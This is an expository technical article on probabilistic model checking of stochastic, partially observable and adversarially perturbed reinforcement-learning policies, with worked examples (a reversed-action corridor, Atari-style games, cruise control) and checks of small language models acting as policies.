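# Verifying agents that act at random, see only part of their surroundings, or face adversaries and faulty actuators

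## Why a learned agent's actions are uncertain and what verification then asks

Formal verification uses proof or exhaustive computation to establish that a system has a stated property, such as never entering a dangerous condition. It covers every run that a mathematical model of the system permits, not just the runs someone tested, so its result is only as good as the model. Engineers have long used it on circuits and network protocols. More recently, researchers have applied it to agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward.

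If a learned agent's situation fully determines its next action and that action's effect, verification can establish whether any run ends in a crash. For many learned agents, the situation doesn't fully determine both, so the sensible question is how probable a crash is. Many of the methods for answering it come from probabilistic model checking, which computes the probability that a model satisfies a property about its behaviour over time. In *Probabilistic Model Checking*, Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025) trace the field to the 1980s, when researchers wanted to prove the correctness of algorithms that make random choices as they run. The best-known general tools for probabilistic model checking are PRISM and Storm.

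### The models

An agent is a program or machine that repeatedly receives an observation and issues an action. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick each action from what it observes. In *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Gross and Spieker (2024) distinguish a deterministic policy, which always picks the same action for a given observation, from a stochastic policy, which may pick different ones. A neural network used as a stochastic policy typically outputs a probability for each available action, and the agent samples an action according to those probabilities.

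The usual model of an agent's surroundings is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of states, actions and the probabilities of moving to each next state, which depend only on the current state and the chosen action. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a children's board game, First Orchard, in which the players try to pick all the fruit from four trees before a raven arrives. A state records the fruit left on each tree, the raven's position and the last throw of the die. Four faces of the die each name a fruit, one moves the raven, and one shows a basket, which lets the player take any fruit. That is the only choice in the game, and everything else is random. Although the game is simple, it has about 22,500 states.

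Once a policy fixes how the player uses the basket, no choices remain, and the MDP becomes a Markov chain: states and transition probabilities and nothing else. For a stochastic policy the chain's probabilities mix two kinds of chance. Write π(a|s) for the probability that the policy picks action a in state s, and T(s, a, s′) for the probability that this action leads to s′. The chain then moves from s to s′ with probability

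P(s, s′) = Σₐ π(a|s) · T(s, a, s′).

In a small example from Gross and Spieker, the policy moves up from position A with probability 0.3, and moving up leads to position B with probability 0.2. No other action leads from A to B, so the chain goes from A to B with probability 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06.

All this assumes that the agent observes the state. A partially observable MDP (POMDP) drops that assumption. *Decision-making under uncertainty* (Badings, Simão and colleagues, 2023) defines a POMDP as an MDP plus a set of observations and a rule that gives the probability of each one. Two different states can produce the same observation, and a policy without memory must treat them alike.

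### Where the uncertainty comes from

Some policies are random by design. Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, list several reasons: a learner has to try unfamiliar actions, it may have to balance conflicting objectives, it may not observe everything, and an adversary could exploit a predictable player (game theorists call randomising over actions a mixed strategy). Exploration matters during training, so some of the randomness in a finished policy may be unnecessary, but the corridor example below shows that some of it is essential.

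Hidden state makes actions uncertain even when the policy is deterministic. Landers and Doryab (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Verification*, describe a car whose policy is to proceed on green but whose sensor can misread the colour of the light. The car always responds to a given observation in the same way, but a red light can produce different observations, so an engineer who knows that the light is red still cannot be certain that the car will stop.

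No one can say how likely a thinking opponent is to make a given move, so Badings and colleagues model the opponent with a stochastic game, an MDP in which the agent chooses the action in some states and the opponent chooses in others. In their smallest example, the opponent keeps the agent from ever reaching its target by making the same move each time the game reaches the opponent's state, whatever policy the agent follows.

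The last source of uncertainty is faulty execution of the agent's commands. If a motor sticks or a message to the brakes gets lost, the action that takes place is not the one the agent issued. The outcome is therefore uncertain even when the policy is deterministic and the agent sees the full state. To account for this, verification needs a fault model that specifies what may happen in place of each command. Robots tend to face several sources of uncertainty at once; Kwiatkowska and colleagues mention unreliable sensors and actuators together with the unpredictable presence of humans.

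### A corridor with reversed actions

Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning gives a three-cell example, restated in *Policy Optimization with Stochastic Mirror Descent* (2019), that shows why an agent might need to act at random. The agent starts in cell 1, and its goal is to leave through the far side of cell 3. It has two actions, left and right, and loses one point with every step.

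- In cell 1, right advances to cell 2 and left does nothing.
- In cell 2 the actions are reversed: left advances to cell 3 and right goes back to cell 1.
- In cell 3, right reaches the goal and left goes back to cell 2.

The three cells look identical to the agent. If it knew where it was, it would go right, left, right and reach the goal in three steps. A deterministic policy without memory has to take the same action in all three cells. Always going left keeps the agent in cell 1, and always going right moves it back and forth between cells 1 and 2, so neither policy reaches the goal.

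Now let the agent go right with probability p, whatever it sees. Let E₁, E₂ and E₃ be the average number of steps to the goal from each cell. Each is one step plus the average over what may come next:

E₁ = 1 + p·E₂ + (1 − p)·E₁
E₂ = 1 + p·E₁ + (1 − p)·E₃
E₃ = 1 + (1 − p)·E₂

Solving for the starting cell gives E₁ = (4 − 2p)/(p(1 − p)). The average number of steps grows without limit as p approaches 0 or 1, where the policy becomes deterministic, and reaches its minimum of about 11.7 at p = 2 − √2, or about 0.59. An agent that adds a little noise to a fixed preference, with a 5 percent chance of taking the other action, needs about 44 steps if it prefers right and about 82 if it prefers left. *Policy Optimization with Stochastic Mirror Descent* reports similar values.

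The best memoryless policy is random in other problems too. *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2015) describes a family of problems in which the agent has a single observation and K actions. Every optimal memoryless policy for these problems gives positive probability to all K actions, and the best probabilities are unequal, as they are in the corridor. Memory is another remedy for hidden state, since an agent that counted its steps in the corridor could choose right, left, right without observing anything.

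A model used to verify the corridor agent has to keep the policy's randomness. At p = 0.6, right is the more likely action in every cell. If the policy were simplified to always choose right, verification would check an agent that never reaches the goal, while the real agent eventually reaches it with probability 1.

Badings and colleagues note that computing an optimal policy under partial observability is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm can do it for every POMDP, and that even finding the best memoryless randomised policy is NP-hard. Checking a trained memoryless policy is much easier if the model is finite, because fixing the policy turns the model into a Markov chain.

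### The probability of arriving within k steps

An average of 11.7 steps says little about how often the agent is late. The quantity that does is step-bounded reachability, the probability of entering a given set of states within k steps. Bacci and Parker compute it by a recursion. Call the set B, and let F(s, k) be the probability of entering B within k steps from state s. Then

- F(s, k) = 1 if s is already in B;
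- F(s, k) = 0 if s is not in B and k = 0;
- F(s, k) = Σ P(s, s′) · F(s′, k − 1) otherwise, where the sum runs over the possible next states s′.

When B is the set of failure states, F is the probability of a failure before time runs out. The same calculation works when B is a goal, as in the corridor, where B is the exit. With p = 0.6, the recursion gives the following values, computed row by row.

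| Steps left | From cell 1 | From cell 2 | From cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.600 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.240 | 0.600 |
| 3 | 0.144 | 0.240 | 0.696 |
| 4 | 0.202 | 0.365 | 0.696 |
| 5 | 0.300 | 0.399 | 0.746 |

The value for three steps is 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.144, because only the sequence right, left, right gets there in time. With four steps left, the agent in cell 1 either moves to cell 2 with three steps left or stays in cell 1 and uses up a step, so the value is 0.6 × 0.240 + 0.4 × 0.144 = 0.202. The same calculation for the next row gives 0.300.

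Extending the table shows that the agent arrives within 12 steps with probability 0.66, so about a third of its runs take longer than 12 steps, even though the average is below 12. The agent needs 24 steps, twice the average, to have a 90 percent chance of arriving. The best policy also depends on whether the goal is a short average time or meeting a deadline. The probability of arriving within three steps is p²(1 − p), which is largest at p = 2/3, not at 0.59, so an agent trained to minimise its average time has not necessarily learned to meet a deadline.

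With finitely many states, a computer can evaluate the recursion by looping over the list of transitions k times. A cart's position and speed can take infinitely many values, so verification first needs a finite model in which each state represents a region of positions and speeds.

### Thresholds and horizons

Bacci and Parker's verification problem includes a horizon k and a threshold p_safe, which a yes-or-no safety property lacks. A policy passes if, from every permitted starting state, the probability of failure within k steps is at most p_safe. Volk and colleagues explain that model checkers can also compute the probability itself, to a stated precision, without a threshold. Requirements with a probability threshold are familiar outside learning. Kwiatkowska and colleagues give the example that the probability of a server taking more than one second to respond is at most 0.02.

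The engineer chooses both numbers, and changing either can change the verdict. The corridor agent at p = 0.6 meets a requirement of 90 percent arrival within 24 steps but not within 23, where its probability of arrival is 0.896. A failure probability means very little without its horizon, because a short horizon can make a failure bound look better than it is. If an agent that is still running has exactly a 1 percent chance of failing in each stretch of 100 steps, its chance of failing within 10,000 steps is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent.

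### Chance and worst case

The recursion averages over what may happen next. This suits a die, the agent's own random draws, and faults whose frequency has been measured, but not an opponent, who has no reason to act according to fixed probabilities. In states where the opponent moves, the analyst therefore replaces the average with the worst option for the agent, which is the one with the largest failure probability or the smallest probability of arrival. If the agent's policy is already fixed, the model becomes an MDP in which the opponent makes every choice. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe this separation of choice from probability in computer security, where the adversary's possible actions are the open choices of an MDP and probability covers such things as randomly generated keys.

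Lack of knowledge can call for the same treatment. Badings and colleagues distinguish randomness in the world from uncertainty that more data would reduce. Their example of the latter is a car whose mass is somewhere between 950 and 1,050 kg. They see no justification for assigning probabilities to the possible masses without information on which are likelier, so a careful analysis has to hold for the whole range. The unknown quantity can also be a probability. In another of their examples, an action leads to one state with a probability between 0.5 and 0.8 and to a second state with a probability between 0.2 and 0.4. The two probabilities must add up to 1, so the first is at least 0.6, and a careful analysis uses 0.6 if the agent wants to reach the first state.

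The corridor example shows how much this distinction matters. The agent can now see its cell and plays right, left, right, but when a command is lost, it stays where it is and tries again. If each command fails by chance one time in ten, the agent arrives within three steps with probability 0.9³ = 0.729, and within four with probability 0.948. If an attacker can instead block any one command, the guaranteed probability of arrival is 0 within three steps and 1 within four. If the attacker can block every command, the guaranteed probability is 0 for any deadline.

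Neither treatment is always the cautious one. Assuming the worst case for truly random faults can give a bound so pessimistic that no useful agent would pass. Averaging over an opponent's past behaviour gives a number that is valid only until the opponent changes strategy. This second mistake is more dangerous because it can't be detected from the calculation.

The model must also specify what the opponent knows. A rock-paper-scissors player who chooses uniformly at random loses a third of the rounds on average to an opponent who moves at the same time, but every round to one who sees the choice first. A worst-case guarantee covers only the opponents included in the model, so a guarantee proved for opponents who cannot see the agent's random choice before acting does not cover one who can.

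### Safe and on time

Landers and Doryab report that verification of learned agents mostly concerns safety (informally, nothing bad ever happens) and liveness (something good eventually happens). Liveness without a deadline is a weak requirement for an agent that acts at random. Any corridor policy with p strictly between 0 and 1 eventually reaches the goal with probability 1, but with p = 0.999 this takes about 2,000 steps on average.

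Two quantitative properties are more useful. An agent is conservative if it keeps enough margin for its probability of failure to stay within a stated limit despite faults. In the notation above, this means F(s, k) for the failure states is at most p_safe when the model includes the faults. An agent is timely if it reaches the goal, or a safe state, within a stated number of steps with at least a stated probability. For the goal, this means F(s, k) is at least p_time.

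An agent can satisfy a safety property without satisfying a deadline property, or the reverse. Suppose there is a pit somewhere in the corridor outside cell 1, and the policy always goes left. The agent's probability of falling in is 0 for every horizon, so it meets any limit on that probability, but its probability of arriving is also 0 for every horizon. If an agent instead arrives on time in 90 percent of runs, it may have been a little late in the other 10 percent or it may have crashed, and the deadline property does not distinguish these cases.

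When an agent has passed both tests over the same horizon, the two results combine by subtraction. If it arrives in time with probability at least 0.95 and fails within that time with probability at most 0.01, then it arrives in time without any failure with probability at least 0.94. This also holds against an opponent, provided each bound is a worst case over the same opponents. The true worst-case probability may be higher than this bound, because the opponent who causes the most crashes may not be the one who causes the most delay.

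An analyst can avoid that slack by computing the combined probability directly. Badings and colleagues call this objective reach-avoid, meaning that the agent must reach the target states, within a time limit if there is one, without entering a bad state on the way. But the result is again one number, which doesn't show how the agent fails. An agent that scores 0.94 may have failed in the other 6 percent of runs by crashing or by standing still, and the difference matters a good deal for most machines.

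## Three small games: counting every action a random policy may take

If a game has finitely many states, an analyst can build the exact Markov chain for a random policy one state at a time. Gross, Jansen and colleagues (2022) had already connected reinforcement learning to the model checker Storm with their tool *COOL-MC*, but for a random policy the tool used only the most likely action in each state. Gross and Spieker kept all the actions, and in one of their three games this changed the computed probability of a collision from 0 to 1.

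### Building the chain

The inputs are an MDP of the game, the trained policy and the property to check. The program then works as follows:

1. Start at the initial state and ask the policy for its action probabilities there.
2. Keep every action with a probability above zero, and add every state to which these actions can lead.
3. Repeat this for each new state until no new ones appear.
4. Combine the policy's and the environment's probabilities into a Markov chain with the formula for P(s, s′) given earlier.
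5. Pass the resulting chain to Storm, which computes the probability that the property holds.

The program only asks the network for its output, so the number of layers and neurons doesn't matter.

Gross and Spieker's example, part of which appeared above, has four positions, A to D. At A the policy chooses UP with probability 0.3 and DOWN with probability 0.7, and never chooses the third action, which is to do nothing. UP leads to B with probability 0.2 and to C with probability 0.8. DOWN leads to C with probability 0.4 and to D with probability 0.6. The chain therefore moves from A

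- to B with probability 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06;
- to C with probability 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.52;
- to D with probability 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42.

Suppose B is dangerous. Keeping only the most likely action, DOWN, removes B from the model and gives a probability of 0 for reaching it. Ignoring the policy and allowing any action shows only that the probability is between 0 and 0.2. Calculating the correct value, 0.06, requires the policy's probabilities.

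After step 3 the program has a smaller MDP that still allows both UP and DOWN. Gross and colleagues use such models deliberately in the 2022 paper, calling them permissive policies. In one example a taxi can't tell whether it has 8, 9 or 10 units of fuel, so the model allows every action the policy would choose at any of these levels. Storm can then compute a best and a worst case, but not a single probability.

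### Stating the property

Storm needs the property in a formal language. Gross and Spieker use probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), which Hansson and Jonsson introduced in 1994. A PCTL requirement combines a probability limit with a condition on runs, such as:

- ◇B, "eventually B": the run enters B at some point, however late.
- ◇≤k B: the run enters B within k steps.
- A U B, "A until B": the run enters B, and A holds in every state before that.

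*Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026) gives the example of a robot that must reach its goal without colliding on the way. The requirement is P≥0.99(¬collision U goal), where ¬ means "not". A reward function can penalise collisions, but it trades them off against progress and can't enforce such a limit. In the same notation, a conservative agent satisfies P≤p_safe(◇≤k failure) in a model that includes the faults, and a timely one satisfies P≥p_time(◇≤k goal). To ask for the probability itself, the analyst leaves out the limit and writes, for example, P(◇goal).

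With a step limit, the recursion for F(s, k) gives the answer. Without one, we solve a set of linear equations for x(s), the probability of ever entering B from state s: x(s) is 1 if s is in B, 0 if no path leads from s to B, and Σ P(s, s′) · x(s′) otherwise.

### Results for the three games

In Freeway, the agent controls a chicken that has to cross a highway, and the game ends when the chicken reaches the other side or a car hits it. In Crazy Climber, the agent climbs a wall and can move left or right to dodge falling objects. Both are simplified versions of Atari games. In Avoidance, the agent shares a grid with two moving obstacles, and a collision ends the game.

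Gross and Spieker trained one policy for each game with proximal policy optimisation, a common algorithm that learns action probabilities. They compared their method with two baselines. One keeps only the most likely action, and the other checks the environment without any policy. Each cell below gives the probability, the number of states and the total time.

| Property | Likeliest action only | Full policy | Environment without policy |
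|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: ever reaches the other side | 0.7 (123 states, 2.5 s) | 0.7 (496 states, 11 s) | 1.0 (496 states, 0.06 s) |
| Freeway: turns back after entering the road | 1.0 (21 states, 0.5 s) | 1.0 (272 states, 6 s) | 1.0 (272 states, 0.07 s) |
| Crazy Climber: ever collides | 0.0 (8,192 states, 146 s) | 1.0 (40,960 states, 1,313 s) | 1.0 (40,960 states, 0.4 s) |
| Avoidance: collides within 100 steps | 0.84 (625 states, 1.5 s) | 0.84 (15,625 states, 1,325 s) | 1.0 (15,625 states, 2.0 s) |

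The last column is an upper bound over all ways of playing and does not measure how well the trained agents play. The 1.0 in the first row means that some player could always get across, while the trained chicken does so 70 percent of the time. In training, the chicken earned one point per crossing and averaged 0.78 over a window of 100 episodes. An average over that few episodes can easily differ from the exact value by several percentage points, and the policy may still have been changing during those episodes.

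Building the model takes nearly all the time because the program has to query the network in every state. This takes about 22 minutes in Crazy Climber, whereas Storm handles the same number of states without a policy in less than a second.

In every row, the full policy reaches as many states as can be reached without a policy, as expected from a network that gives every action at least a small probability. This removes much of the advantage COOL-MC had on larger problems. In the 2022 paper, Gross and colleagues tried a 10 × 10 grid with two obstacles, but Storm ran out of memory on its MDP, which has about 1.08 million states and 119 million transitions. With one action per state, the chain still had a million states but only 29 million transitions, and Storm could check it. The random policies in the table keep between 58 and 72 percent of the environment's transitions, so they would shrink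 the model much less.

### Why the likeliest action can mislead

In Crazy Climber, a player who follows the full policy is certain to collide, while one who always takes the most likely action never does. Gross and Spieker report this gap but do not analyse it, so the following analysis is an inference from their numbers.

The Crazy Climber property has no time limit. In a finite chain, if a collision remains possible from every state the player can visit, the probability of an eventual collision is exactly 1, however small the chance at each step. A player with a 0.001 chance of colliding at each step has a 9.5 percent chance of colliding within 100 steps (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰) and a 63 percent chance within 1,000. The result of 1.0 therefore doesn't show whether a player collides, on average, once in 1,000 steps or once in 100,000.

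The training record suggests that this player isn't especially clumsy, since its average reward was 76.22, at one point per level climbed. Its most likely actions may keep it safe by holding it in a single column out of five, which would fit the state counts, as 8,192 is exactly a fifth of 40,960. An occasional random sidestep would then expose it to objects falling in the other columns.

A step limit, if long enough, would have made the result more informative. For an earlier Crazy Climber agent, the 2022 paper gives a probability of 0 that the game ends within 15 steps, but 15 steps are too few to reveal a small risk per step.

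The error from checking only the most likely action has an upper bound if the policy departs from that action with probability at most ε in any state. An agent that follows the full policy and one that always takes the most likely action can then behave identically until the first departure, so their probabilities of failing within k steps differ by at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. For ε = 0.001 and 100 steps, the difference is at most 9.5 percentage points. For ε = 0.05 and the same number of steps, the bound is 99.4 points, which is too loose to be useful.

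Checking only the policy's most likely action gives neither an upper nor a lower bound, because the error can go in either direction. In Crazy Climber this check misses the danger, and in the corridor with reversed actions it misses the agent's eventual success.

In Avoidance the two checks agree to two decimal places, though the two agents may behave differently. The check of the full policy has 25³ states and the other has 25², which would fit a 5 × 5 grid where the agent moves around under the full policy but never leaves its cell when it always takes its most likely action. If so, moving around makes almost no difference to this agent's chance of a collision. A constant collision risk of about 1.8 percent per step would produce the 0.84 in either case.

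The correct check depends on how the engineer will run the agent. If the deployed agent always takes the most likely action, the first column of results applies. For Crazy Climber, the simplest fix would be to switch off the randomness.

### What the method assumes

Gross and Spieker's method needs discrete states and actions, and someone has to supply the environment's transition probabilities. The policy must choose actions based on the current state alone, which excludes agents with memory unless the model's states include that memory.

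The last assumption is harmless for a game whose rules are known, but not for a hospital. In *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) applied the tool to a model of intensive care derived from about 17,000 patient records. The trained policy achieved the highest possible survival probability in the model. However, it relied mostly on the doses already given and much less on the patient's changing condition, which Gross regards as a weakness that could make it fail outside the training data. Storm's probabilities are exact for the model, but any error in the estimates from the records carries over to them. Volk and colleagues show that Storm also supports MDPs with ranges in place of single probabilities, which an analyst could use to include some of that uncertainty in the result.

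### Language models that choose actions

The same construction works for any program that maps a state to an action, including a language model. In *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) described each state in a prompt, asked the model for a move and parsed the answer into an action. They tested five small models (roughly 1.5 to 7 billion parameters) on three tasks. In Taxi, the agent must not run out of fuel. In Frozen Lake, it must cross a 4 × 4 grid of slippery ice with four holes, where it moves as intended a third of the time and otherwise slips to one side. In Stock Market, it trades shares and must avoid bankruptcy. The table compares the models' probabilities of failure with those of policies trained by reinforcement learning.

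| Policy | Taxi: runs out of fuel | Frozen Lake: falls in | Stock Market: goes bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0 | 0.98 | no result in 5 hours |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1 | 0.97 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 1 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Trained by reinforcement learning | 0 | 0.18 | 0 |

Mistral's 0 on Frozen Lake, apparently the best result in that column, comes from a policy that never reaches the goal. Its chain has only four states, and any route from the start to the goal passes through at least seven tiles. An agent that always answered "up" would slide back and forth along the top row and produce the same chain of four states and ten transitions. A deadline property would catch this safe but useless behaviour. DeepSeek's 0 on Taxi also needs careful interpretation, because two of its answers were invalid in a chain of only six states.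 The parser can substitute a default when it finds no valid action, so the result depends on the model, the prompt and the parser together.

Gross and colleagues fixed the random seeds so that each prompt always produced the same answer. Ollama, the software they used to run the models, did not provide the probabilities of possible next tokens (the pieces of text a language model produces one at a time). They could therefore check only one action per state, and they left exact checking of a language model's random choices to future work.

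Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) did check random choices of text in another paper, *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, which treats each partial text as a state. Their tool, LLMCHECKER, keeps the most likely next tokens until their combined probability reaches a threshold α or it has kept k tokens, and sends the remaining probability to a terminal state. With α = 0.8 and k = 15, five tokens of text from Mistral 7B produced about 255,000 states and took about 13 hours to model and check. The text began "The player won because", and the probability that it would come to lean towards male terms was 0.0365.

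That figure is best read as a lower bound, because the discarded text may contain male terms too. If the tool keeps exactly 80 percent of the probability at each step, 0.8⁵, or 33 percent, remains after five tokens. Counting the terminal state as a failure would give an upper bound of about 0.71. The cut-off resembles the most-likely-action check, except that the chain records how much probability it leaves out. The loss may also be small in practice. For a two-token text from Gemma 2B, capping the choice at nine tokens reduced the model from 9,637 states to 499 and changed the result only from 0.005 to 0.004.

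In the weight-space paper, Gross gave DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro the environment's MDP and had them write the weights of a small policy network directly, without any training. Storm then checked the network. In all 18 runs on Frozen Lake, a taxi task and Stock Market, the first network achieved the best possible probability of success. For Frozen Lake this was 0.822, so the trained policy's 0.18 chance of falling in was about the lowest possible for an agent trying to reach the goal. Comparing these results with those from 2025 isn't a fair measure of progress, because the models were different and received much more information about the task. All the policies were again deterministic.

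One of Gross's further runs shows why a high rate of good decisions can't replace the check. The taxi had to complete two jobs without ever carrying a passenger while it had less than 4 units of fuel. The first network chose an optimal action in only 37.9 percent of states, yet it met the requirement with probability 1, because the policy never visited the states where its mistakes mattered. After the language model corrected its mistakes on a list of optimal actions, the share of states with an optimal action rose to 98.4 percent, but the probability of meeting the requirement fell to 0. One round of feedback from the model checker restored that probability to 1.

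Model checking can also provide the correct answers for testing what language models understand about a task. In *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking*, Gross and Spieker (2026) asked three language models questions such as which action is best in a given state or which of two states is safer. Across seven environments, Qwen3.5 scored 0.85, Gemma 4 31B scored 0.70 and Gemma 3 1B scored 0.43, while random answers scored 0.51. On the harder Frozen Lake states, the two larger models each named a best action only 55 percent of the time.

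All these experiments use environments for which someone has written an MDP, but a language-model agent that browses the web or edits files has no such model. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) found no study in its collection that applies PCTL model checking to the plans of language-model agents. Outside the collection, it mentions AgentGuard, which learns an MDP from an agent's behaviour and checks it while the agent runs. The survey similarly proposes learning Markov chains from recorded runs. A chain learned this way would lack any transition missing from the recordings, so a rare but dangerous action could disappear from the model, much as it does when an analyst keeps only the most likely action.

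## Cruise control and pendulum: bounding a random neural policy over continuous states

A grid game has finitely many states, so a program can query the policy in each one. It can't do this when one car follows another, because the distance between them can take infinitely many values. Bacci and Parker developed a method for random neural policies in continuous settings and tried it on three tasks: keeping a ball bouncing, following another car and balancing a pendulum. For each task, they computed an upper bound on the probability of failure within a fixed number of steps.

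If an agent with two actions starts from one known state and the physics is deterministic, a seven-step run can unfold in at most 2⁷ = 128 ways, even when the states are continuous. A program can then add up the probabilities of the runs that end in failure. But an agent may start anywhere within a range, and each starting state has its own failure probability. Bacci and Parker had already faced this problem in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which deals with faulty actuators. In both papers, they reason about whole regions of states at once.

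### Regions in place of states

An abstraction is a finite model that covers every behaviour of the original. Each of its states stands for a region of the real state space. For example, one abstract state might contain every situation in which the gap to the car ahead is between 20 and 25 metres and is closing at up to 2 metres per second. The program starts with the region of permitted starting states. For each action, it computes a region that contains every state the action could lead to, and it repeats this until it reaches the time limit. It counts a region as a failure if the region contains even one failure state.

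The shape of the regions matters a lot. Bacci and Parker use template polyhedra, which are convex shapes whose sides must face directions from a fixed list. For example, a rectangle limits each variable separately, while an octagon also limits the sum and difference of two variables.

Suppose an object's position and speed are both between 0 and 1. After one unit of time, its position has increased by its speed, and its speed is unchanged. Its possible states now form a parallelogram with an area of 1. The smallest rectangle around it covers positions from 0 to 2 and speeds from 0 to 1, so its area is 2 and half of it is unreachable. One unreachable corner has position 2 and speed 0, but only an object with speed 1 can reach position 2. If that corner were a failure state, the rectangle would cause a false alarm. An octagon can also bound position minus speed, which is still between 0 and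 1, so it matches the parallelogram exactly. After a second step, the true area is still 1, but the octagon's area is 2 and the rectangle's is 3.

This excess is called over-approximation. It can add behaviours that the real agent lacks, but it never removes a behaviour that the agent has.

### Why the bound is never too low

A random policy may have different action probabilities at different points of a region, so the abstraction records a range of probabilities for each action. A model with ranges in place of single probabilities is an interval MDP. It doesn't specify where in the region the agent is or which probabilities within the ranges apply there, so the analysis assumes whichever position and probabilities make failure most likely.

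Write F(s, k) for the real probability of failure within k steps from state s, as before, and F̂(ŝ, k) for the worst case that the interval MDP allows from a region ŝ. Bacci and Parker's theorem states that F(s, k) ≤ F̂(ŝ, k) for every state s in ŝ. The proof works up from zero steps:

- With no steps left, F(s, 0) is 1 only if s is a failure state. The region ŝ then counts as a failure too, so F̂(ŝ, 0) is also 1.
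- Suppose the theorem holds for k − 1 steps. From s, each action leads to a state inside one of the next regions, and that region's value is at least as high as the state's. Averaging the region values with the policy's real probabilities at s therefore gives at least F(s, k). Those real probabilities lie within the recorded ranges, so the worst case over the ranges is at least as high again.

The real probabilities must add up to 1, but the proof in Bacci and Parker's appendix uses every upper bound at once, and these can add up to more than 1. The argument above avoids that step and reaches the same conclusion.

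If the bound is below the permitted limit p_safe, the policy meets the limit. A bound above p_safe is inconclusive, because the policy may be unsafe or the regions may be too coarse.

### Bounding the network's probabilities

The last layer of the network produces one number per action, and the softmax function turns these outputs into probabilities. If the outputs are z₁, z₂ and so on, action a has probability

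π(a) = exp(z_a) / Σ_b exp(z_b).

The analysis needs the smallest and largest values of π(a) over a region with infinitely many points. Bacci and Parker find them with mixed-integer linear programming, a method for maximising or minimising a linear expression when the constraints are linear and some variables must be whole numbers. Their networks consist of ReLU neurons, each of which computes a weighted sum and replaces it with 0 if it is negative. This rule is linear on either side of zero, so one 0-or-1 variable per neuron can record which side its sum is on. The network can then be written as linear constraints, and so can the region, because its sides are flat. A solver finds the exact minimum and maximum of each output by solving two optimisation problems per action.

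Softmax is not linear, so it has to come afterwards. An action is most likely when its own output is as high as possible and all the others are as low as possible. If output b lies between l_b and u_b, then

- π(a) is at most exp(u_a) / (exp(u_a) + Σ_{b≠a} exp(l_b));
- π(a) is at least exp(l_a) / (exp(l_a) + Σ_{b≠a} exp(u_b)).

If the network's output is between 1 and 2 for braking and between 0 and 1 for accelerating, the probability of braking is at least e/(e + e) = 0.50 and at most e²/(e² + 1) = 0.88.

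Bacci and Parker's paper has a different formula for the upper bound, with 1 − l_b in place of l_b. In the example this gives e²/(e² + e) = 0.73, which is not an upper bound because a state with outputs of 2 and 0 would have a braking probability of 0.88. The same formula appears in Bacci's doctoral thesis, *Formal Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021), which also presents the method. The formula can't be right in general, because adding 10 to both outputs leaves every softmax probability unchanged but moves the formula's result from 0.73 to almost 1. The slip may have arisen because subtracting from 1 would make sense for the probabilities of two actions. A misprint alone would not affect the results below, but if the software used the formula as printed, some of them may not be true upper bounds.

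Even the correct formula can give looser bounds than necessary, because the solver bounds each output separately. Suppose the two outputs rise together, with the braking output exactly 1 above the accelerating output everywhere in the region. The braking probability is 0.73 at every point, but the separate bounds still give 0.50 to 0.88. With two actions, softmax depends only on the difference between the outputs. This difference is also linear, so the same solver could bound it directly and obtain the exact range.

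### One worst-case step by hand

Once the ranges are known, the recursion from the corridor example needs one change. At each step, the program must choose, from within the ranges, the probabilities that add up to 1 and make failure most likely. This procedure is called robust value iteration.

Suppose a region leads to three others: a crash, a near miss and a safe region, with values 1, 0.5 and 0. A region's value is the worst-case probability of failure from there in the remaining time.

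| Next region | Value | Permitted probability | Worst-case probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | 1 | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Near miss | 0.5 | 0.2 to 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Safe | 0 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.4 |

The program first assigns every region its minimum probability, which uses 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.7. It then assigns the remaining 0.3, starting with the most dangerous region. The crash gets another 0.2, which brings it to its maximum, and the near miss gets the last 0.1. The worst case is therefore 0.3 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.45.

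Using all three maximums would give 0.55, a valid but looser bound, because the probabilities would add up to 1.4. Assigning the spare 0.3 in the opposite order gives the best case, 0.25. After a single step, uncertainty about the policy already separates the worst and best cases by 0.20.

### Splitting regions where behaviour varies

A large region may contain some states where the agent nearly always brakes and others where it nearly always accelerates. The probability range for each action can then be close to [0, 1], which is almost uninformative. Bacci and Parker therefore split every region that has a range wider than a set limit φ.

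To choose a cut, the program samples points from the region, runs the network on them and picks the action whose probability varies most. It then tries each direction in the template to find the cut that best separates high probabilities from low ones. Integer programming is slow, so the program uses it only when the sampled probabilities vary by at most φ, to check that the true range is also within φ. The random sampling doesn't weaken the guarantee, because it affects only where the cuts go.

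Greater precision requires more octagons. In a toy example from Bacci's thesis, lowering φ from 0.3 to 0.1 increased their number from 111 to 573. The limit φ controls the error in each step but not over a whole run, where the spread can grow. If the probability of an action is between 0.9 and 1 at each of seven steps, the probability of taking it seven times in a row is between 0.48 and 1, so the spread grows from 0.1 to 0.52. The thesis is mistaken in saying that the spread along a path of k steps stays below φᵏ, which would shrink quickly as k grows.

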